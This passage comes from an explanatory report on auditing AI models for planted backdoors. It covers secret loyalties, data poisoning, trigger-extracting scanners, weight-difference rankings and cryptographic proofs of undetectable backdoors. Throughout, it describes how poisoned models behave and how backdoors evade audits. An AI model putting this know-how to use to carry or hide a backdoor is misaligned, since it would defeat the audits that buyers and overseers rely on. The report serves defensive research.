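Knowing the beneficiary helped a little. The highest detection rate for any one technique at level 4 was 17% (five of 30 answers), for direct questions to the 7B model. The original Qwen models produced no detections at any level.

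Even these low figures overstate how well an auditor would do. A judge model flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers discarded the roughly one third that it had flagged by mistake, which they could do because they knew exactly what the loyalty was. A hospital would have to work out which confessions were true, and pressing a model about hidden objectives often produces false ones.

The fixed techniques failed at level 3, even though the auditor had half of the trigger, because they mostly ask the model about its loyalty instead of acting out the situation that activates it. Petri acts out situations, and Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model and level. At the first three levels, its conversations never activated the loyalty, and its scores didn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals. The auditor model could play an angry extremist, but it lacked the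 name of the politician to support.

With full knowledge, Petri activated the loyalty in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models, according to the researchers' own reading of the transcripts. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations. Small models are easily led into such answers, so an auditor who had only the trained 1.5B model's transcripts could have correctly concluded that it had a loyalty, but from evidence that didn't support that conclusion.

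A better comparison is to audit the same model using different politicians' names. When the researchers put four other names into the full-knowledge audit of the 7B model, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who suspects a particular beneficiary can therefore test that suspicion, as long as the audit also includes names that nobody suspects.

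### Monitoring the training data

The most successful audit in the study did not involve questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on mixes of ordinary and poisoned conversations, with 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations. Black-box audits did even worse than before, with no technique above 3.3% at level 4.

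The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each training set and, without mentioning loyalties or politicians, asked it to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. At the highest level of poisoning, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At the middle level, three of five were, and at the lowest, one of three. Someone who read those 15 conversations would have found nine examples of an assistant encouraging extreme acts for the same politician.

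This is an impressive result for a few hundred ratings, but it depends on how much of the data is poisoned and how bad the poisoned conversations look. When 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains about three of them on average, and about one sample in 24 contains none. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss much rarer poison, such as the 250 pretraining documents described earlier.

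Phantom Transfer is a counterexample, because the poisoned data looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data. Neither of the two main filters, one based on word counts and the other on a language model's judgement, caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the language model how the attack worked and whom it favoured. Filters of the same kind also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did little better than removing examples at random. Models trained on the remaining data still acquired the preference in most cases. Monitoring is a good way to find crude poisoning, and the hospital should ask for the data if it can get it, but a clean report doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

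### Small samples and adaptive tests

Thirty completions are too few to measure a technique's success rate precisely. If a technique never succeeds in 30 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds five times, the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these ranges suggest, because the 30 completions came from only ten prompts. This study therefore does not establish that direct questions work better than text completion, or that a 32B model is easier to audit than a 7B one.

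When the cells are combined, the three trained models gave 21 revealing answers out of 450 at level 4, and the original models gave none out of 450, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across the first three levels, there were no detections in 1,350 answers. For an auditor who didn't know the beneficiary, asking the same questions a few thousand more times would probably not have helped, and asking different questions would have been better.

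Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible beneficiary with every plausible condition, but point out that this soon requires too many tests. For example, 50 beneficiaries and 20 conditions give 1,000 combinations, and running 20 Petri conversations for each would mean 20,000 conversations.

An adaptive test would spend the budget less evenly. Suppose the auditor begins with only four conversations per combination, and the right combination activates the backdoor half the time, as in the full-knowledge audit of the 7B model. The chance of seeing the payload at least once is

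1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

Suppose also that 2% of all other conversations look suspicious for innocent reasons. About 78 wrong combinations would raise an alarm. Testing each of these in another 20 conversations brings the total to roughly 5,600, a little over a quarter of the original number. The saving depends on a low rate of false alarms. With the small Qwen model, which produced loyal-looking answers 70% of the time without any training, nearly every combination would go through to the second round. The saving also depends on a strong payload. If the right combination worked only 5% of the time, the first round would miss it in about four cases out of five.

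An adaptive auditor can also follow partial reactions. Lamerton and Roger's fourth model had a less selective loyalty and also reacted in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. It reacted most often to those who resembled the real beneficiary, including in nine of 17 conversations about one of them. An auditor who noticed this could have tried more politicians of the same kind until the rate stopped rising. The three main models gave an auditor almost nothing to follow, with at most one reaction in 100 conversations. Against a backdoor that selective, an adaptive test can drop combinations that look clean, but its first round still has to include the right one.

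## Inspecting the weights

If the hospital has the file for version 2, it can look for a backdoor without first guessing the trigger. A model can respond to a trigger only if its weights make it process that phrase, date or topic differently from others. An auditor can look for the weights responsible, except in the cryptographic constructions mentioned earlier, which no efficient inspection can find. But they may be a tiny fraction of several billion numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

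The auditor's options depend mostly on whether a reference model is available to compare with the suspect model. If so, the auditor can study how the two differ. Otherwise, the auditor runs the suspect model and watches for signs that backdoored models tend to share.

### Getting the model to recite its training examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may recite some of them, including the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used this tendency to build a scanner, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs no reference model, and the auditor doesn't have to know the trigger.

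The scanner starts by giving the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes the user's message itself, as in the user-sampling technique from AuditBench, and often answers it. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, because different settings produce different text.

To find recurring fragments, the method then groups similar outputs, keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Pieces of the strings from the largest group become the candidate triggers.

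To narrow these down, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. The three parts measure signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models:

- A is the average *attention* from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, meaning how heavily the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is unusually low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately.
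- H is mainly the *entropy* of the output, a measure of how uncertain each next token is. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token nearly certain, so H falls.
- D is a scaled log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. If the candidate makes that answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if putting a candidate in front of the questions raises the similarity by more than 0.5, for example from 0.05 to 0.95. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it runs a program that searches the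 code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger word made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and its top candidate for the trigger was exactly right in 25. Two of the successful candidates shared almost nothing with the trigger except one punctuation mark, but still produced the hostile sentence every time.

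The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The scanner flagged five of them, but one of those detections is doubtful because the candidate trigger was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the real one. A fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code, and the published results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test. On that test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It came close to flagging Llama-2-13b-chat, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers unusually alike.

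The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates, and in the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger. Two of those pieces were long enough for a person to recognise a repeated hostile sentence, so an auditor should read the ten candidates as well as the verdict.

The scanner needs the weights and enough hardware to run the model, but no training. It detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. The earlier scanner's running time grows with vocabulary size, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

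These are the best results so far for a method without a reference model. The test models were unusually likely to memorise the trigger, though, because it appeared in half of their fine-tuning examples. On average, between 42% and 95% of the text the scanner extracted contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload. A backdoor that relies on fewer examples may leave much less memorised text to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried unprompted sampling on a backdoor of their own, and only one of 512 generations was related to it. Roughly 5% of the training examples for their backdoored models contained the trigger. The scanner relies on recurring fragments, so it would probably discard one that appeared only once in 512 outputs.

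Lazarus edits leave the scanner nothing to extract, so the search for unusual neurons described earlier is a better choice for them.

The scanner also relies on more knowledge of the payload than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ and δ differently for the two payloads, and the last step works only if its test can detect the payload. Detecting an extra command of the kind the SilentCall agent issued would require a third test. The researchers suggest that others could write such tests, and they acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

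### Probes and features

An older approach judges one input at a time from the model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers did this for backdoored models with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

w·h + b

and raises an alarm when the result is above a cut-off. The list w and the number b come from training on contrasting examples. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, generic pairs of examples were enough to predict when the model would misbehave, so the researchers did not need the trigger to train the probe.

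A probe takes very little compute to run and could check every request after the hospital starts using version 2. It is less useful for deciding whether to accept the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. Until somebody sends the trigger, the probe can measure only normal behaviour.

Researchers can also break activations into more readable parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which one trigger switches the language from English to French and another switches it to German.

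In the larger model, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's output. At one layer, the best French and German features both scored 0.946 on F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1. When the researchers artificially activated French features, the model continued up to 95% of ordinary prompts in French, but activating German features produced German continuations for at most 7%.

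Antoun and colleagues knew both triggers and used them to find the features, so their method is more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding a new one. Their work also suggests that switching off a suspicious feature may not repair a model, because the backdoor may still work without it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the payload and wants to find the trigger, such as a particular year. They looked for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the payload, then compared that change with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what the trigger means. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

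### Which words a weight difference affects

With a reference model, the auditor can subtract what the two models have in common. Let W be a matrix of weights in the suspect and W_ref the same matrix in the reference. The weight difference is

ΔW = W − W_ref

If a weight is 0.53 in the suspect and 0.50 in the reference, its entry in ΔW is 0.03. The drift test in SilentCall measured only how far the suspect's weights had moved. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a method that uses ΔW to find part of the trigger.

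Inside a model, each token k becomes a list of numbers, x(k). If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, the matrices that process tokens in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this token more than others. Khilar measures that effect by multiplying ΔW by x(k) and taking the length of the result, averaged over the matrices at one place in the network:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

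Suppose ΔW has two rows, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.01). A token with x = (1, 0) scores 0.3, while a token with x = (0, 1) scores 0.01. Fine-tuning has changed the model's handling of the first token 30 times as much as its handling of the second.

These raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because any fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore needs to know what is normal for each token, which takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the base model, plus another to serve as the reference. They don't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect. From them, the auditor calculates each token's usual score μ(k) and its standard deviation s(k), and then computes

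z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

Suppose a common word scores 0.50 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its z-score is 0.4. A rarer word scores 0.30, but clean fine-tunes average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its z-score is 10 and it ranks far higher. Khilar compared the two rankings on three backdoors and found the trigger every time with the standardised scores, but never with the raw scores.

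In Khilar's worked example, the model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is present. Then it agrees with whatever the user suggests, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito.

This phrase is four tokens long. Khilar's program computes z for all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters. The top remaining token is "ledger". An auditor can then try likely phrases containing that word instead of testing all of the about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

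### Results and limits of the ranking

Khilar wrote down the procedure before applying it to new triggers. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Each backdoor was trained separately, but there were only six different triggers among the 14. The result was six out of six on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports it separately because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly.

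The auditor can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor, by comparing its highest z with the highest z from clean models. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with much smaller steps than the others. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight difference to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

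The method needs white-box access to the suspect model but never runs it, which helps if running it might be dangerous. Preparing the lists x(k) with the base model takes under 15 minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse them for other suspects. Training the clean fine-tunes takes longer, and a buyer would have to repeat it for each new base model.

The main reason for caution is that none of the models tested had more than about 0.5 billion weights, while those a hospital might buy can be hundreds of times larger. The tested models also all learned one synthetic task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Because the method discards everything except words, it would miss a trigger made only of digits, such as a year. An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

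Finding a high-ranking token doesn't give the auditor a part of the model to remove. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor would want to know about that, since it suggests that somebody had tried to plant a backdoor.

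Whether the hospital could use the method depends on how the developer made version 2. If it is a fine-tune of a small public model, the hospital could hire someone to train the clean fine-tunes. If the developer trained its own model from scratch, there is no public base model to subtract. The hospital could subtract version 1 instead if the developer built version 2 from version 1 and version 1 is clean.

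### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues train their own reference model, so they don't need the suspect's exact ancestor. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for remaining differences.

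For a prompt x, one measure of the difference is

s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here h_ref and h_suspect are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt. When they point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the layer adds nothing to the score.

The researchers tested every suspect model with the same 5,180 prompts, divided by theme into 518 groups of ten. One of their backdoored models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't activate the backdoor. Yet the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, and the group on obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about three. If the scores of 518 ordinary groups followed a normal distribution, fewer than one would exceed three standard deviations on average.

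An auditor can therefore come close to the trigger without sending it, which none of the black-box methods could reliably do. This may even help with triggers that combine two conditions. One model favoured redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups about policy scored highly, and so did one in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. These are useful leads, although not every auditor would infer "federal employee" from "civil rights lawyer".

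Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant groups much higher than chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random orderings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. In two of the models, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters with no related topics, so the method could not identify it. It still ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

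The evidence is less independent than it looks. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain such topics, though a hospital's own collection might not. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged which groups were relevant.

Another problem is that the method ranks groups, so one will come first even in a clean model. In the public Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, to which the researchers had added no backdoor, the top group was politically sensitive topics about China. They attribute this to the model's later training and say that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it. When deciding whether to accept a model, the hospital would have to investigate the top groups with behavioural tests before calling anything a backdoor.

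Each audit requires access to the suspect model's activations and one fine-tuning run, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction training. The suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so these tests are more realistic than Khilar's. In a preliminary experiment with the Harry Potter model, attempts to hide the backdoor from the method reduced the backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 48% or less. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one backdoor and one type of attempt.

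The ranking might be most useful for choosing topics for the behavioural tests in the previous section. In the secret-loyalty study, auditors who knew nothing about the politician found no sign of the loyalty. A list of the 20 most unusual topics could have given them a place to start, though nobody has tried combining the ranking with behavioural tests on that model.

### Why one number is not enough for larger models

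Many people customise a language model with an *adapter*, a small file of weight changes that they add to a public base model. The most common kind is LoRA, which stores each change as the product of two narrow matrices. Adapters are convenient to audit because they already contain the weight difference, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights from the customised model's.

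Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried to detect backdoors in adapters with a single number. For each matrix in the model, Lelle took the typical size of the change,

r = √(average of the squared entries of ΔW)

and then the standard deviation of r across all 196 matrices. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and never runs the model.

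With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, the score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the poisoned ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was therefore 1.00, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

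With 7 billion weights, the AUC fell to 0.65. The four clean adapters scored 5.78 to 6.32 (in units of 10⁻⁵) and the 19 poisoned ones 5.73 to 6.42, so the ranges almost coincide. The random seed now affected the scores more than poisoning did. Whether poisoned or clean, all adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and all those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning shifted the average score by about a quarter of the clean scores' standard deviation, compared with 4.2 standard deviations at the smaller size.

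None of Lelle's 18 other statistics made the method work. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. The backdoors were no weaker in the larger model, which needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one.

Cut-offs also failed to carry over between adapters of different *rank*, the width of the two narrow matrices. The cut-off for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read an adapter's rank from its settings, but would need clean adapters of that rank to recalibrate the cut-off.

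On Llama 3.2 1B, a different model family, the original statistic was almost useless, with an AUC of 0.56, while four related statistics scored 1.00. These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test included only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a meaningless statistic separates the two groups perfectly one time in ten, so trying many statistics will probably turn up one that appears to work.

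*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses several measurements instead of one, but its method still needs a separate detector for each model family. It covers three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Khilar points out that trained detectors of this kind require labelled examples, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model. That may be worthwhile for a public repository, but not for a hospital with one adapter to check.

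A behavioural test transferred better from the smaller model to the larger one in Lelle's experiments. Lelle put unusual phrases in front of ordinary prompts and measured whether any changed the answers. With the cut-off from the smaller model, the test correctly classified all seven adapters tried on the larger one, six of which were poisoned. However, some of the phrases were very similar to the trigger, and an ordinary auditor could not deliberately include such phrases without knowing the trigger. When Lelle removed them from the tests on the smaller model, the method still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

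### Few clean models, uncertain false-positive rates

All these studies tested far more backdoored models than clean ones, so they reveal little about how often a buyer would reject an honest model by mistake. If a detector flags none of n clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. The table applies this to the methods above, treating the clean models as independent examples of what a buyer might encounter.

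| Method | Needed besides the suspect's weights | Main cost | Clean models flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for memorised text | Nothing | 510 generations and scoring of candidates | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Vocabulary ranking from weight differences | Base model and six clean fine-tunes | Training the fine-tunes | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Activation matching | A clean public model, usually of the same family | One fine-tuning run for each suspect | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | Unknown |
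| Adapter statistic at 1.5B | Clean adapters for the same base model | Under a second | No separate clean test | Unknown |

Lelle set the cut-off for the adapter statistic at the highest score among the four clean adapters. By symmetry, a fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above it.

A high false-positive rate is less of a problem if the method also supplies a candidate trigger. The hospital can add the candidate to the start of a few hundred requests and see how the model responds, then try the same phrase on version 1 or an unrelated model. An adapter's score of 1.06 doesn't provide a phrase to test, so the buyer can only reject the adapter or look for other evidence.

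### What TrojAI learned

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme, compared these approaches over several years and many kinds of model. Its final report divides detection into *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, and *trigger inversion*, its name for trigger reconstruction. Participating teams submitted detectors to be run on models they had not seen, which made it harder to tune a method to the test.

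Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has a set of reference models. It works much less well on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Lelle's adapters are a clear example of the same problem within one model family.

Trigger inversion needed much more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Searching for triggers is much harder in language models. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

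This verdict seems a little too broad given the Microsoft scanner's results. The scanner searches only text that the model has memorised, which makes trigger reconstruction practical for some language models with up to 14 billion weights. But the triggers it found were fixed phrases, so the objection about abstract triggers still stands. Activation matching is more promising for abstract triggers, since it found topics near the trigger in models of 7 billion weights, but it requires more work from the auditor.

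Detectors that worked on image classifiers also often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. A buyer of scanning software should therefore ask the vendor for results on models of the same type and similar size as its own, including ones without backdoors.

Removing a backdoor is harder still. TrojAI's methods could reduce the danger, but Reese and colleagues say defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. In Khilar's small models, another pass of training on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%. Deleting the recovered token from every prompt worked better, cutting the average rate from 100% to 5% across six triggers, but it protects only against the trigger the auditor has found. If the hospital finds a working trigger in version 2, it should reject the checkpoint instead of trying to repair it.

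## What inspection of a finished model cannot rule out

The inspection methods in the previous section miss some backdoors, and better methods may catch more. But for certain kinds of model, researchers have proved that no practical detector can succeed. These proofs matter to the hospital because a vendor may offer it a report that version 2 is "clean", and they limit what such a report can show. Most of them, though, rest on conditions that today's language models don't meet.

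### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Suppose a referee tosses a coin, trains a model honestly if it lands heads, and plants a backdoor if it lands tails. An auditor receives the finished model and has to say which happened. The auditor's *advantage* is

P(flags the model, if it has a backdoor) − P(flags the model, if it is honest)

A detector that flags 80% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.75, the difference between the two rates. A detector that flags 30% of each has an advantage of zero, so its flags don't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

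A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can get an advantage much above zero. Proofs of undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is hard, usually one that cryptography already relies on. They would fail if someone found a fast way to solve that problem.

A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if even unlimited computing power gives only a small advantage. The relevant measure is the *total variation distance* between the two training processes,

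d = ½ × sum over all possible models M of |P_backdoored(M) − P_honest(M)|

which equals the largest advantage that any detector can have. If d = 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 15% of backdoored ones.

Both definitions compare a dishonest training process with an honest one, so a proof can depend heavily on what it counts as honest.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

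In the loan example from the first section, a company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application so that the bank's classifier will approve it. Goldwasser and colleagues offer two ways to build such a classifier. One uses a *digital signature*, the technique that lets a phone check whether an update comes from the manufacturer. Only the holder of the secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key.

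The backdoored classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature. Honest applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the original classifier decides them. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the result instead.

Even if the bank can query both this classifier and a copy without the backdoor, it cannot efficiently find a single application on which they differ, because doing so would mean forging a signature. This limit is much stronger than the one on testing with random prompts, where an auditor could hope to do better by choosing the prompts more cleverly. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

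Catching one fraudulent application wouldn't help the bank much. The bank could replay it to show that the classifier misbehaves, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing signed examples doesn't let anyone make new ones.

An auditor with white-box access can find the signature check, because it is in the weights and the construction does not disguise it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. An auditor who found it would still be unable to activate the backdoor, but would hardly need to, because a loan classifier has no legitimate use for a signature check.

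Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive the buyer's fine-tuning, but the buyer would presumably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works for a simple kind of network that uses *random Fourier features*:

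h(x) = sign of [w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m·cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))]

Here x is the list of numbers that describes a loan application. Each g is a list of random numbers that the developer draws once, and g·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Each b is a single random number. Training sets only the weights w.

A dishonest developer has to tamper only with the draw of the g's. They look like ordinary random numbers, but for a secret list k, every g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore moves every cosine by half a turn, and

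cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

A cosine of 0.81 before the change becomes −0.81 afterwards. Every term in the sum changes sign, so a refusal becomes an approval.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these g's from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar proof, based on a different hard problem, applies to another common type of network with one hidden layer.

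This backdoor is much easier to expose after an attack than the one with signatures. The trigger is always the same list k, so an auditor who has an application from before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one version from the other.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with ordinary numerical software, which shows that an attacker doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. This is weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because they ran only a few tests and an untried one might find it, and they did not reproduce the link to lattice problems.

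A more awkward objection is that someone without the key can efficiently fool this classifier at least as well as the key's owner can. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports this observation and credits it to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key requires much smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, they had not analysed how well an outsider could do. If the objection is right, the construction still proves that weights can hide a secret, but the secret gives its owner no real advantage, and the bank's classifier would be easy to fool even if the company were honest.

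### Why unlimited computing power may not help

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that avoids this weakness and is statistically undetectable. It works in deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a table A of random numbers from a bell curve, with m rows and n columns, and training never changes it. It compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between their inputs by very much.
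- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The secret is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and produce almost the same output. The developer can change every pixel of any picture this way and know that the output will barely change. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. Unlike the loan key, z doesn't let its owner choose the output.

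To measure what the secret is worth, they define the backdoor's strength as

(smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference with the secret)

A strength above 1 means that the secret gives its owner a power that outsiders lack. Their main result, Theorem 7, is that any efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints has a backdoored version with

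total variation distance of at most about √(m/n)

strength of at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β)

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, they give a distance of around 0.1 and a strength of around 10²⁷/β. The claim about strength needs standard cryptographic assumptions, but the claim about distance needs none.

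Unlimited computing power doesn't help. An auditor who had it could find z by trying all 2ⁿ possible lists, but the same search would succeed on an honest model. With n = 100 and m = 10, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. For a random list, each of the ten numbers in Az is typically around 10 in size, and the probability that all ten lie within 0.02 of zero is about 10⁻²⁸. An honest table therefore has more than 100 such lists on average. A backdoored table has them too, and the difference is that its developer knows one.

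The backdoored process leaves a faint trace, because it is slightly more likely to produce tables with smaller entries. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that adds up the squares of all the entries. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest tables and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from one table to the next. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, the test would flag about 51.4% of backdoored models and 48.6% of honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do much better as n and m grow.

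Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At these sizes √(m/n) is 0.57 and the formula for strength gives less than 0.02, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In a separate test of a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted list brought Az about 200 million times closer to zero than the best of three search algorithms did. They acknowledge that a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable, though they think it may still be computationally undetectable.

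The second constraint also excludes many ordinary networks. A classifier that chooses among ten categories usually has to compress its numbers again near the end, which the proof doesn't allow. The demonstration therefore used a network that outputs a long list of numbers for each picture instead of naming the item of clothing.

### Pretrained image models

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the guarantee to the kind of image classifiers people download. Their attack adds a faint pattern to the layers nearest the output and covers it with random noise. They prove that detecting the pattern is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points spreads equally in all directions or slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

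Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across nine combinations of model and dataset. On one standard set of photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time for all three types of model. But accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the hospital would have rejected the models under its one-point rule without inspecting the weights.

The proof also depends on comparing the backdoored classifier with an unusual honest model, a copy of the original with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such weights don't occur naturally. An auditor might be unable to tell the backdoored model from the noisy copy but still easily tell both from a normal model.

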